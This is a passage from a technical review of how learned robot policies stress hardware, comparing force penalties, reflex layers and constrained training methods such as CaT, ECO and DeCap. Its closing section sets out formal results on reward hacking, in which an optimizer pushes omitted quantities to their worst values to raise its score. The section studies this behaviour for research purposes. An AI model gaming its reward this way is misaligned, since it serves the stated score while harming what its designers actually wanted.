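| IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 / 21.2 N | 87% | 9.8 / 20.5 N |

At the same gain, the penalty roughly halved the average force on the peg but reduced it by only 16% on the gear. The weight $\beta$ was four times as large for the peg, which may explain the difference.

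Lowering the controller gain to 400 without a force penalty had a similar effect on force. Compared with FORGE's penalized policy, the average force was slightly higher on the peg and lower on the gear, and the peak forces were lower on both. An engineer who only wanted less force could soften the controller, but the penalized policy succeeded more often, by 20 percentage points on the peg and 16 on the gear.

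FORGE's peak forces averaged 12.8 and 15.1 N, above the highest training threshold of 10 N, so the penalty did not act as a hard limit.

Noseworthy and colleagues also tested the peg task at five gains, with a force threshold of 7.5 N. With force sensing, the average force stayed low at all five gains. Without it, forces varied widely between trials and often exceeded the threshold at the higher gains. IndustReal's force also rose with the gain. IndustReal trains its policies in simulation with gains so low that the controller can push with at most 3 N. Its developers chose gains for real robots that allowed 15 N or more, so the deployment gain influenced the force more than anything the policy had learned.

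Too much force harmed the assembly in these trials by making parts slip in the gripper. The nut slipped out every time under policies trained without the penalty, while FORGE threaded it in 69% of trials and IndustReal in 36%. The peg was less sensitive to force. IndustReal inserted it about as often as FORGE did but used 70% more force on average, so the success rate didn't reflect the extra load. The force measurements came from the arm's joint sensors, but the trials didn't test for damage to the arm.

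Some tasks need high force only at one moment. A snap-fit buckle took 15 N to close, so Noseworthy and colleagues started with a force threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each failed attempt. The buckle closed in all ten trials, usually on the third attempt. When they used a high threshold from the start and varied the starting position more, success fell to 6 in 10 because the buckle slipped in an unstable grasp. Searching gently and then pushing hard would need a threshold that changes during the task.

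### A reflex layer below the task policy

Another approach corrects the joint targets without changing the task commands. Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained a *reflex policy* that sits between the source of the commands and the joint controllers. In place of force measurements, it uses half a second of joint angles and of the gaps between target and actual angles, which widen when something blocks the arm. They trained it in simulation against virtual springs, planes and rails, penalizing excess force, joint speed, joint-limit violations and abrupt commands, but not joint torque.

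In one test, a humanoid lifted a 1 kg box between its palms. A script set the hand targets between 7.5 and 17.5 cm inside the box, far deeper than necessary. A conventional controller calculated the joint angles for those targets and tried to reach them, so the error between target and actual angles grew as the targets got deeper. At 17.5 cm, its joint control became unstable and the arms shook violently.

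The reflex policy kept the joint targets near the surface of the box and lifted the box at every depth. The joint error, which is roughly proportional to motor torque, stayed below 12 degrees. In simulation, the palm force never exceeded the 2 N training threshold. The robot has no force sensors, so the force on the box is known only from simulation. The hardware results indicate only the load on the robot.

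Nguyen and colleagues then trained separate peg-insertion policies on top of the reflex policy and the conventional controller, and ran them on a real arm. With a clearance of 0.1 mm and no position error, the success rates were almost equal, at 100% with the reflex policy and 96% with the conventional controller. The average forces, estimated from motor currents, were 4.8 and 8.9 N. At 0.02 mm, the success rates were 58% and 22%, and the average forces were 7.4 and 18.9 N. The reflex policy still produced peaks of 20 to 40 N, well above the 10 N threshold that both insertion policies received.

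In simulated tests on rough surfaces, Nguyen and colleagues also varied the conventional controller's stiffness from a quarter to twice its normal value. Raising the stiffness made the controller follow free-space motions more accurately but press harder. No setting matched the reflex policy on both accuracy and contact force.

A force limit at the hand does not protect whatever touches the rest of the arm. Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, trained an arm to wipe a whiteboard with a controller that yields at the tool. Their full method also estimates contact anywhere on the arm from the joint measurements and lets the arm yield in the direction of the contact. When an unfamiliar object was on the board, the policy swung the arm sideways into a plastic bottle. The baseline pressed the bottle with nearly three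 times the force of the full method and visibly deformed it. The measured harm was to the bottle. Training had included no unexpected contact with the arm, so the policy had no chance to learn to avoid it.

### Force in vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train most of them to imitate recorded demonstrations, so training often has no reward to which they could add a force penalty. How hard the robot presses depends on the demonstrations, the controller and how quickly the model reacts.

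*ForceDelta-VLA* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such policies on nine real tasks, including plug insertion and drawer opening, with the same controller settings and safety limits for all. It did not report joint torques. On the single-arm robot, the average peak force was 18.9 N for π0.5, a widely used VLA without force input, and 15.2 N for ImplicitRDP, a smaller policy that uses force measurements, though their success rates over all nine tasks were similar, at 47% and 45%. The paper's own method, which adds fast force-based corrections to a slower VLA, reached 82% with an average peak of 11.8 N.

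Slow reactions add force because the arm keeps following an old plan after it touches something. If the target advances at 5 cm/s, a delay of 200 milliseconds moves it another centimeter into the object, which adds 8 N at a gain of 800 N/m. When Dong and colleagues added a 200-millisecond delay in two insertion tasks, the average peak force rose by 3.7 N for the policy with the fast corrections and by 9.6 N for a slower policy without them.

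These averages cover only successful trials, which probably hides some of the worst forces. In failed insertions, the connector often jammed while the planned motion kept pushing forward. Similarly, in one pair of recordings from *PaCo-VLA* (2026), an ordinary VLA's failed insertion produced a sharp force spike, while a run with a protective layer beneath the model stayed within its force limit. Averaging over successes also makes policies harder to compare, because a policy that succeeds mostly at gentle tasks will appear gentler.

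*Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) avoids this problem by counting excessive force as a separate kind of failure. Its policies learned from demonstrations to pull objects out of clutter. The policy that used vision alone failed to react to large contact forces 412 times, compared with 22 for one that also received force measurements. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also identifies two main causes of failure, which are not responding to contact force and making small movements imprecisely. Across almost 2,500 real trials, its method for addressing both achieved an average success rate of 66%, compared with 41% for the best earlier method.

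### Equal success, different loads on the robot

Policies with similar success rates can also differ in how smoothly they move an arm. *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two VLAs, π0 and π0-FAST, on a set of simulated tasks where both succeeded equally often. π0-FAST finished 1.5% sooner but scored 34.5% higher on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The measure squares the jerk, so typical jerk was about 16% higher. In another simulated test, removing 5% of π0's weights lowered its success rate by only 0.2% but lengthened the hand's path by 46%.

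Longer and jerkier movements plausibly mean more work for motors and gears, but Li and colleagues did not measure heat or wear. They used motion as a stand-in for energy use because simulators model motors and heat too poorly to estimate it directly.

Policies for robot hands rarely have a reward for good contact. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods, including 21 that teach a hand to turn an object it is holding. About half of the 21 penalize effort, but only three score the contact between hand and object. Success rates are also hard to compare across the survey, because no two papers define success the same way and only 70 of the 113 state how many trials a rate is based on.

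Even the list of penalties in a paper may not match the training code. Abuelsamen found that the released code for PenSpin, a method for spinning a pen, includes an action penalty but sets its weight to zero in every configuration. The published results may have come from a different configuration, so this doesn't prove that training ran without the penalty.

### Wear and breakage in robot hands

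Hand motors have to be small, so designers often give them high gear ratios. According to *EyeSight Hand* (2024), this design tends to make the motors overheat under continuous load, and its high reflected inertia raises the risk of breakage, as it does in a leg on landing.

Published accounts of damage under learned policies are mostly brief remarks. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), learned policies controlled a real LEAP Hand, an inexpensive research model. Its joints overshot and its structure bent under load, so the developers narrowed the range of several joints and set a speed limit below the hardware's maximum. The fingers also gradually came loose with repeated use. This was not a controlled wear test, though, and an inexpensive hand might loosen under any controller.

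Abuelsamen also mentions DeXtreme, a system that taught an Allegro hand to turn a cube. Most of its real trials used a hand with a malfunctioning thumb, though nothing links the malfunction to the policy. Its developers listed the thumb among four possible reasons for weaker results on hardware but didn't test which one mattered.

Scripted endurance tests provide better measurements, but they show what a hand can withstand rather than what a policy does to it. In *LEAP Hand* (2023), an Allegro finger raised and lowered a 25 g plush die five times a second. After 15 minutes it began to fail, and eventually its motor overheated so much that the finger didn't move on one grasp in three. The die was so light that most of the effort probably went into friction and moving the finger itself. Newer hands did better in their designers' own tests. *ORCA* (2025) reports 2,250 grasps of a plush toy over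 2.5 hours without a breakdown, with fans cooling the motors. *Ruka-v2* (2026) reports five hours of continuous finger movements without a thermal shutdown.

In the ORCA hand, the touch sensors wore out long before the motors. According to Abuelsamen, the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps, and sensor wires on three fingertips snapped after about 4,500 to 7,000. At one grasp every four seconds, that is between two and eight hours of use. A new fingertip could detect a force of 0.05 N, while a degraded one needed 6.38 N. A policy that closes the fingers until it detects contact would then press more than a hundred times as hard, which can damage the object.

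Heat can also lower the success rate. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes a small arm that learned in simulation to lift a cube by imitating examples. The real arm succeeded in all 20 trials with its motors below 45 °C. It succeeded in 15 of 20 after work under load heated the shoulder motor above 50 °C, and in 14 of 20 when the wrist was hot too. A short test that starts with cool motors would reveal neither this loss nor the overheating that Zhang and colleagues found in the wrists of their load-carrying humanoid.

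## What do constrained training methods protect, and how well?

Most of the protective terms in the previous sections are penalties, and each penalty needs a weight. A small weight barely changes the policy, while a large one may teach the robot to stand still, as aibo did when its noise penalties started at full strength. Constrained methods instead let engineers state a limit in physical units, and the training algorithm sets how strongly to enforce it.

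These methods are good at keeping torque and joint speed within limits. They do much less to reduce landing shocks, and none of the methods below limits motor temperature or gear load.

### Why engineers moved limits out of the reward

In 2023, Kim and colleagues used a small simulated example to illustrate the trouble with weights. A four-legged robot had to move forward faster than 1 m/s while using little torque. At first its feet slid at 1.1 m/s on average, parts other than its feet kept touching the ground or each other, and it didn't trot as intended.

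The researchers first tried to fix these faults with penalties. A slip penalty with a weight of 1 did nothing useful. A weight of 10,000 cut slip to 0.05 m/s, but the reward for speed dropped from 0.96 to 0.78. A weight of 1,000 seemed about right, with slip at 0.09 m/s, until they added a penalty for the wrong gait and slip rose to 0.12 m/s. This tuning took nine training runs.

With constraints, it took three, compared with nine without them. An experienced engineer would probably have started with better weights, so this comparison overstates the saving. The more useful result is that adding a constraint on the gait did not push slip above its limit of 0.1 m/s.

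Reward weights also transfer badly between robots. Kim and colleagues tuned a twelve-term reward for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and then used it on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and bent its joints far from the intended posture. The constrained version worked on both robots with the same settings, except that the torque weight was adjusted automatically for mass. Limits on torque and joint speed are easy to set because they come from the robot's description file.

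### A barrier around eleven limits

Kim and colleagues' full method used eleven constraints of two types. Six were *probabilistic constraints*, which limit how often something happens. These covered joint angle, joint speed, joint torque, contact by parts other than the feet, the body's height and tilt, and the timing of footfalls. The other five were *average constraints*, which limit the mean of a physical quantity. These covered unwanted body motion, contact velocity, minimum foot clearance, maximum foot height and left-right symmetry. Only three terms remained in the reward, for following the commanded velocity, keeping squared torque low and moving smoothly.

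They enforced the limits with a *logarithmic barrier*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected total of cost $k$, and $d_k$ is its threshold. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the cost nears the threshold, which pushes the policy away from it. The push is 50 times as strong at 99% of the threshold as at 50%. A larger $t$ confines the push to a narrower band near the threshold.

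The logarithm has no value once the cost exceeds the threshold, which is where an untrained policy usually starts. Kim and colleagues therefore loosened each threshold temporarily at every update $i$:

$$d_k^{\,i}=\max\big(d_k,\ J_{C_k}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,d_k\big),\qquad \alpha=0.02$$

Suppose the permitted violation rate is 0.025 and the current policy's rate is 0.30. The temporary threshold is then 0.3005, just above the current rate, so the barrier pushes the rate down strongly. As the rate falls, the threshold falls with it, until the policy meets the permitted rate.

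In simulation, the policies for all seven robots met every limit. Contact velocity averaged 0.10 to 0.15 m/s on the six four-legged robots, whose limit was 0.2 m/s. It averaged 0.35 m/s on Atlas, a humanoid whose limit was 0.5 m/s.

The result depends partly on $t$. When $t$ was 10, 100 and 1,000, Raibo's contact velocity settled at 0.07, 0.15 and 0.20 m/s, respectively, under the same limit of 0.2 m/s. The strictest setting, 10, made the robot worse at following commands, while the loosest, 1,000, let unwanted body motion reach 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. Constraints still need some tuning, though Kim and colleagues used one setting for every robot.

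They also checked compliance on the real Raibo, using about 25 minutes of sensor data from outdoor routes. The violation rates were 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for joint torque, all well below the threshold of 0.025.

These rates are averages over the joints, so on a twelve-joint robot, a rate of 0.002 over 25 minutes is equivalent to one joint spending 36 seconds beyond its torque range. The threshold would have allowed seven and a half minutes.

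The check covered only the three quantities that the robot's sensors measure directly, so it is unknown whether the feet also stayed within the slip limit outdoors, on grass and slippery slopes.

### Clamped penalties

A simpler option is to penalize only the part of a cost that exceeds its threshold:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)-\kappa\sum_k \max\big(0,\ J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big)$$

A *clamped penalty* pushes back on a policy with constant strength when a quantity is above its threshold and not at all when it is below. A policy that gains reward by using more of that quantity will therefore tend to settle right at the limit. The best-known version is an algorithm called P3O.

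When Kim and colleagues tried a clamped penalty on Raibo, contact velocity and the rate of joint-angle violations both ended exactly at their limits. Contact velocity was 0.20 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s under the barrier. The barrier policy earned more reward and used slightly less torque.

Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared several constrained algorithms to find ones suited to practical use in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*. The 2024 conference version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, covers five. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) describe this work as using a modified P3O on a wheeled four-legged robot. They say this approach made the policies safer and the reward easier to tune, but required a more complicated algorithm.

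### CaT: violations that cut future reward

Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted something they could add to ordinary training with a few lines of code. Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), gives each violation a probability of ending the policy's future reward:

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ caps the probability.

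For example, the torque limit for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, was 3 N·m. Suppose the running maximum violation is 1 N·m and a joint reaches 3.4 N·m. The violation of 0.4 N·m is 40% of the maximum, so with a cap of 0.25 the termination probability is 0.1. The simulated robot keeps walking, but training multiplies all its reward from that moment on by 0.9.

The discount factor was 0.99, so a violation that removes a tenth of future reward loses about as much as ten steps of reward, or a fifth of a second of walking. A policy that violated the limit by this much at every step would keep only about 8% of its total reward. A brief violation can still increase the total if it earns more reward than it loses, for instance by preventing a fall.

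The running maximum shrinks as the policy improves, so the same excess gives a higher probability later in training. Once the maximum has fallen to 0.5 N·m, a torque of 3.4 N·m gives a probability of 0.2. Only the worst violation at each step counts, so if a hard landing already gives a probability of 0.3, a torque violation that would give 0.1 at the same moment does not raise it.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap to 1 for the limits they considered most important, which they call hard constraints. These prohibited knee or body collisions and limited the contact force on each foot to 50 N. For the other limits, including torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, the cap rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set every cap to 1, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained policy nearly always violates some limit.

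In simulation on flat ground, at least one joint exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time under CaT, compared with 8% under a clamped-penalty baseline. CaT also earned 15% more reward. But the baseline was the researchers' own reproduction of P3O, which learned only after they moved two of its constraints into the reward. Kim and colleagues' clamped-penalty policy had a torque violation rate that rounded to zero on a different robot with different limits. The 8% is therefore probably due more to this setup than to clamped penalties in general.

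The measurements on the real Solo-12 are more informative. Four trained policies each made ten attempts per obstacle on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. On average, at least one joint exceeded 3 N·m 0.5% of the time, and 1.1% of the time on the platform. The policies succeeded in 79% of attempts.

In a second version, the researchers turned the task into a constraint on how far the robot's velocity could stray from the command. Success rose to 91% and torque violations to 1.7%. The two versions differed most on stairs that the robot had to climb sideways, which the first version often did not attempt. A robot can easily stay within a torque limit by not attempting an obstacle, so a violation rate means little without the success rate.

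CaT's 0.5% also isn't directly comparable with Raibo's 0.2%, because Chane-Sane and colleagues counted the time any joint was over the limit, while Kim and colleagues averaged over joints. If Raibo's violations never overlapped, some joint was over its limit for up to 2.4% of the time.

CaT sets a 50 N limit on foot force, the constraint that matters most for hard landings, but the paper gives no figures for compliance with it in simulation or on the robot. Training also used physics steps of 5 milliseconds, which spread out shorter impacts. The robot's joint controllers were deliberately soft to absorb impacts, so even if measurements had shown soft landings, they would not have shown how much the constraint contributed.

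### The Bolt biped and its average foot force

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) did report a foot force in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*. They used CaT to train Bolt, a small two-legged robot that has no arms, uses the same motors as Solo, and has feet that each touch the ground at a single point. They constrained foot force, torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, and rewarded the robot only for following the commanded velocity.

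The researchers estimated the ground reaction force on the real robot from its joint measurements, as a guide to damage from foot impacts. The mean force was 90% of the robot's weight, give or take 6.2%, at every walking speed. They conclude that the robot respected the force constraint in practice.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the mean, because the total upward force averages out to the robot's weight however hard the robot lands. If the mean covers only the time when a foot is on the ground, 90% implies that both feet shared the load about 11% of the time. A 5-millisecond spike of five times the robot's weight at each landing would leave the mean unchanged, because the force during the rest of the step would be slightly lower.

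Checking the constraint would require knowing the peak force in each step, preferably from a sensor in the foot, and the limit itself, which the paper doesn't give. The researchers also trained Bolt to jump, and it made more than 50 jumps in a row. They report no forces for these jumps, which probably have the hardest landings. Their conclusion lists fragile hardware among the remaining obstacles.

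### ECO: a price on energy

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, constrained energy instead of torque. They worked with BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall that weighs 4.8 kg, and used a *Lagrange multiplier*, which acts like a price that training adjusts automatically:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\beta\,(J_C(\pi)-b)\big)$$

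The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost $J_C$ is above its limit $b$ and falls while it is below. Suppose the limit is 60 J, the policy uses 100 J and $\beta$ is 0.001. In this simple form, $\lambda$ goes up by 0.04 at each update, so energy becomes steadily more expensive until the policy uses less. (Huang and colleagues used an optimizer that also adapts the size of each step.)

The researchers chose the energy limit by trial. An ordinary policy used about 100 J in a 24-second episode at 0.1 m/s. They tried limits from 20 to 100 J in steps of 20, and 60 J, an average of 2.5 W, gave the best balance between saving energy and staying upright. A second constraint kept the gait symmetrical.

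The table gives results from the real robot, averaged over ten runs of ten seconds each. The baseline policy's reward included an energy penalty. The model-based controller plans its motion from the robot's physics and uses no learning.

| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W |
| Baseline policy | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W |
| ECO | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W |

ECO used less than half the power of the baseline policy and stayed below its limit. Huang and colleagues chose runs with similar speeds from a larger set, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves some room for selection bias. They also tried nine weights for the baseline's energy penalty in simulation, but low weights saved little energy and high ones made the robot unstable.

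The energy constraint counts only mechanical power, so a motionless joint adds nothing to it, however hot its motor gets. The constraint therefore does not discourage BRUCE from standing in a deep crouch. Huang and colleagues also removed the usual penalties on torque and joint speed because they expected the energy constraint to replace them.

BRUCE walked with straighter knees than under either baseline and needed less knee torque, so its motors probably ran cooler, though the paper doesn't report temperatures and the leg motors are liquid-cooled. Because the robot has no precise force sensors in its feet, Huang and colleagues infer lighter footsteps from the lower knee torque. But as with Solo8, much of the initial impact doesn't show up in motor torque.

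### Which algorithm works best?

Huang and colleagues compared four constrained algorithms in simulation, with ten training runs each. The Lagrange multiplier met the energy limit quickly and reliably. A clamped penalty also met it but took longer. The barrier missed the limit with a coefficient of 1 and met it with a coefficient of 10, but the larger coefficient shortened the episodes. CRPO, which switches between raising the reward and reducing a violated cost, met the limits, but its training was unstable.

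Kim and colleagues had found that the barrier worked better than the clamped penalty. Their result may differ from the one in *ECO* because they used temporary thresholds, which the barrier formula in *ECO* lacks, or because one study used four-legged robots and the other used humanoids.

The methods rank differently again on a third task. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up using constraints instead of a reward. Neither CaT nor the Lagrangian method that Huang and colleagues preferred learned the task, but a Lagrangian method built on a different learning algorithm did. Several constraints applied only at the last moment of an episode, and both failed methods also struggled with that kind of constraint in a separate test on a simple pendulum. The best algorithm seems to depend heavily on the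 robot and the task.

### Too many limits at once

Kim and colleagues met eleven limits on four-legged robots and on a simulated humanoid, but Huang and colleagues had trouble meeting five on BRUCE. Episodes became much shorter when Huang and colleagues added constraints on self-collision, contact velocity and foot clearance to the original two. The barrier and clamped-penalty methods failed to meet the contact-velocity limit, and no algorithm met the self-collision limit.

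The researchers suggest that a humanoid has fewer ways to walk within every limit at once, because its feet give it a small base of support. The training algorithm may also have predicted self-collisions poorly from the information it received. The researchers therefore kept slip and contact force in the reward as penalties. The force penalty starts at 50 N per foot, slightly above BRUCE's weight of 47 N.

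Enforcing one limit can also make another harder to meet. In simulated tests on Tachyon 3, Ishihara and colleagues added their constraints one at a time. With only the final pose and falling constrained, the legs turned at up to 3.0 radians per second. When the researchers also prohibited the body from touching the floor, the peak speed rose to 8.9. Adding a speed limit of 2 radians per second brought the peak down to 1.1, but body contact rose from 0.1% to 1.0%. When they also constrained the body's final tilt, the peak speed was 1.7 radians per second and body contact was 0.6%.

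Each figure is an average over ten runs, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. The near-tripling of leg speed is less likely to be noise. It suggests that the robot avoided the floor by swinging its legs faster, which training did not discourage until the researchers limited leg speed.

### DeCap: separate limits for arms and legs

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCap, a method for the Unitree G1. A walking humanoid's legs have to react quickly to uneven ground, while its arms should stay steady, especially when carrying a load. A single whole-body limit loose enough for the legs leaves the arms free to shake, so DeCap has two sets of limits.

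| Quantity | Arms | Legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Change in commands | 5 rad/s | 20 rad/s |
| Joint acceleration | 20 rad/s² | 600 rad/s² |
| Joint torque | 4 N·m | 20 N·m |
| Joint speed | 1.5 rad/s | 10 rad/s |

The researchers based these limits on measurements of an ordinary walking policy, not on what the motors can withstand. Staying within them shows that the robot moved calmly, but not how close its hardware came to damage.

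DeCap builds on CaT but starts to act before a violation, at 70% of the limit. Between 70% and 100%, the termination probability is

$$\delta = p\,\big(1-(1-u)^2\big),\qquad u=\frac{q/\epsilon-0.7}{0.3}$$

where $q$ is the measured quantity, $\epsilon$ is its limit, and $p$ is 0.5 for the arms and 0.25 for the legs. An arm joint at 3.4 N·m is at 85% of its limit, so $u$ is 0.5 and the probability is already 0.375. Under CaT, it would be zero. Above the limit, the probability keeps rising from $p$ toward 1 as the violation grows.

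In simulation, DeCap exceeded its limits on acceleration and changes in commands in 0.10% to 0.16% of time steps. A policy with well-tuned smoothness penalties came close, at 0.15% to 0.31%. An ordinary policy with a simple smoothness penalty exceeded the limits in 5% to 8% of steps. The paper gives no violation rates for torque or joint speed.

DeCap also beat CaT, but Panchal and colleagues had trained their CaT baseline with the looser leg limits for the whole body, so its training didn't enforce the arm limits. For the arms, the average change in commands was 1.63 with CaT, 0.83 in an intermediate version with separate limits for the arms and legs, and 0.65 once the early penalty was added. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the arms their own limits.

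When the early penalty started at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training went badly and the arms exceeded their acceleration limit in 3.5% of steps. A steeper penalty cut violations to 0.05% or less, but the robot's average speed error rose from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s.

Over three runs of each method on the real G1, average arm acceleration was 54% lower with DeCap than with the smoothness penalties. Leg acceleration was only 6% lower, although mechanical power in the legs fell by 27%. DeCap thus reduced acceleration most in the joints that carry the least load in walking. It doesn't limit contact force or heat, and it still treats foot slip as a penalty in the reward.

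The robot also walked with a 1.2 kg weight attached to one hand, a load absent from its training. It completed every run with DeCap, but with the baseline, an operator had to intervene. Holding a weight steady still heats the wrist and elbow motors, and smoother motion does little to reduce that heating.

### Why a satisfied constraint does so little

Most of these methods stop influencing a policy once it is comfortably within a limit. A clamped penalty and CaT have no effect below the limit, and DeCap has none below 70% of it. A Lagrange multiplier falls toward zero if the cost stays below its limit.

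The barrier always pushes the policy slightly toward lower cost, and Kim and colleagues say this is why slip kept falling even after the policy had met the slip limit. It can't do the same for torque, because their torque cost only records whether a joint is outside its range. With a limit of 40 N·m, torques of 5 N·m and 39 N·m both have zero cost. Only the squared-torque penalty in the reward favors the lower torque.

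This matters most for heat, because none of these torque constraints, if set to the Go2's peak limit, would prevent the steady 6 N·m that overheats its thigh motor. Changing the reward can also raise torque. When Kim and colleagues gave Raibo a steeper reward for following commands and adjusted the weights, its velocity error fell by 26%, but their measure of torque use rose by 19%.

### Averages that hide peaks

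A limit on an average allows values above it as long as enough lower values offset them. If the average contact velocity is limited to 0.2 m/s, a foot could slide at 2 m/s for 5% of its contact time and at 0.1 m/s for the rest. The average would be 0.195 m/s, which satisfies the constraint, but a slide at 2 m/s could easily make the robot fall.

Restricting how often a limit is exceeded has a similar weakness with short impacts. Suppose engineers added a foot-force limit to Kim and colleagues' method with the same permitted rate of 0.025, or 2.5% of the time. A foot that lands twice a second and exceeds the limit for 5 milliseconds each time is over it 1% of the time. The robot could therefore land too hard at every step, 7,200 times an hour on each foot, and still comply. The size of the spike wouldn't matter either, since a force just over the limit counts the same as one ten times as high.

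The average also covers all the simulated robots. If a tenth of them climb steep stairs and exceed a torque limit 20% of the time, while the others exceed it 0.5% of the time, the overall rate is 2.45%. This would count as compliance during training, but a real robot that spends its day on steep stairs would still exceed the limit 20% of the time.

CaT and DeCap avoid part of this problem because they penalize every violation, and larger ones more heavily. For impacts, this is clearly better than allowing violations at a set rate. It still depends on the simulator producing a realistic peak force and on training recording that force before it fades.

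For heat, however, a limit on average squared torque is the right kind. Engineers could set one for each joint, at about 33 (N·m)² for the Go2 thigh motor. They would need to apply it to each simulated robot separately, so that low torque on flat ground could not offset high torque on stairs. None of the constrained methods here did this.

### What each method covers

In the table, "limit" means a constraint, "penalty" means a term in the reward, and a dash means neither. The last row lists what the researchers measured on a real robot.

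| | Kim and colleagues | Chane-Sane and colleagues (CaT) | Roux and colleagues (Bolt) | Huang and colleagues (ECO) | Panchal and colleagues (DeCap) | Ishihara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | Limit and penalty | Limit | Limit | – | Limit | – |
| Joint speed | Limit | Limit | Limit | – | Limit | Limit |
| Joint acceleration | – | Limit | Limit | – | Limit | – |
| Contact force | – | Limit | Limit | Penalty | – | – |
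| Slip | Limit | – | – | Penalty | Penalty | – |
| Energy | – | – | – | Limit | – | – |
| Temperature | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gear load | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Measured on the robot | Violations of angle, speed and torque limits | Torque violations | Mean foot force | Mean power | Mean acceleration, speed and power | Success only |

Constrained training could also fill the two empty rows. Engineers could constrain each motor's temperature using the predictions of Ségas and colleagues. To protect gears, they could use CaT to put a hard constraint on the knee torque from ground contact, which Haarnoja and colleagues penalized, but they would first need to know how much shock the gears can take.

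## Does training push unpenalized stress up, or only ignore it?

When a motor overheats under a learned policy, training may have pushed the heat up because the movements that heat the motor also earn more reward. Or training may have ignored the heat, so the motor gets as hot as the gait happens to make it.

If stressing the hardware increases reward, penalizing the stress will reduce performance somewhat, and longer training without a penalty will probably increase the stress. If training simply ignores the stress, a modest penalty should remove much of it with almost no loss of performance.

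### A theorem about omitted quantities

The theoretical case for the first explanation comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, each of which the designer wants more of. For a robot, these could be walking speed, the coolness of each motor and the remaining life of each gear. The optimizer gets an objective that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The model assumes that:

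- more of any attribute is always better for the designer;
- all attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute;
- the objective increases with every attribute it includes and does not depend on the others;
- the optimizer eventually pushes its objective as high as the possible states allow.

Each attribute $k$ also has a minimum, $b_k$. If the process settles at a final state $s^*$, then

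$$s^*_k = b_k \quad\text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

In the final state, every motor is at its highest possible temperature. If one were cooler, letting it warm slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the optimizer could use to increase speed. That would raise the objective, so the state would not be final.

A second theorem shows that the designer's total value eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can get bad enough. This requires that the possible states with total value above any given level form a closed and bounded set, which rules out trades that stay worthwhile forever.

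In the paper's example, a content recommender has four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. An equal split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. Optimizing for only two of them raises those two to 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, so the total falls to 14.1.

The second assumption often fails for robots, because a motor can stay cool without using up anything that walking requires. With a 5 kg payload, the Go2 drew about 40% less power under the thermal policy than under the baseline at the same commanded speed. Training also stops well short of the best possible reward. The theorem is therefore a good guide only where protecting a part competes with the task.

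Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a milder result. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities and puts less than the ideal amount into those its evaluation omits. It also gives some weight to the designer's true goals. Without that weight, it would put no effort into the omitted qualities. That case fits a walking policy, which is shaped by its reward alone.

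Wang and Huang add that a quality the reward omits can still improve through effort on a related one. On the Go2, for example, an ordinary squared-torque penalty lowered the highest predicted motor temperature by 51 degrees, although the reward had no temperature term.

### Hackable rewards

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly on what the designers actually wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected training reward, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be its expected score on the true reward, which for a robot would also count heat and wear. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

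$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the training reward and worsens the true one.

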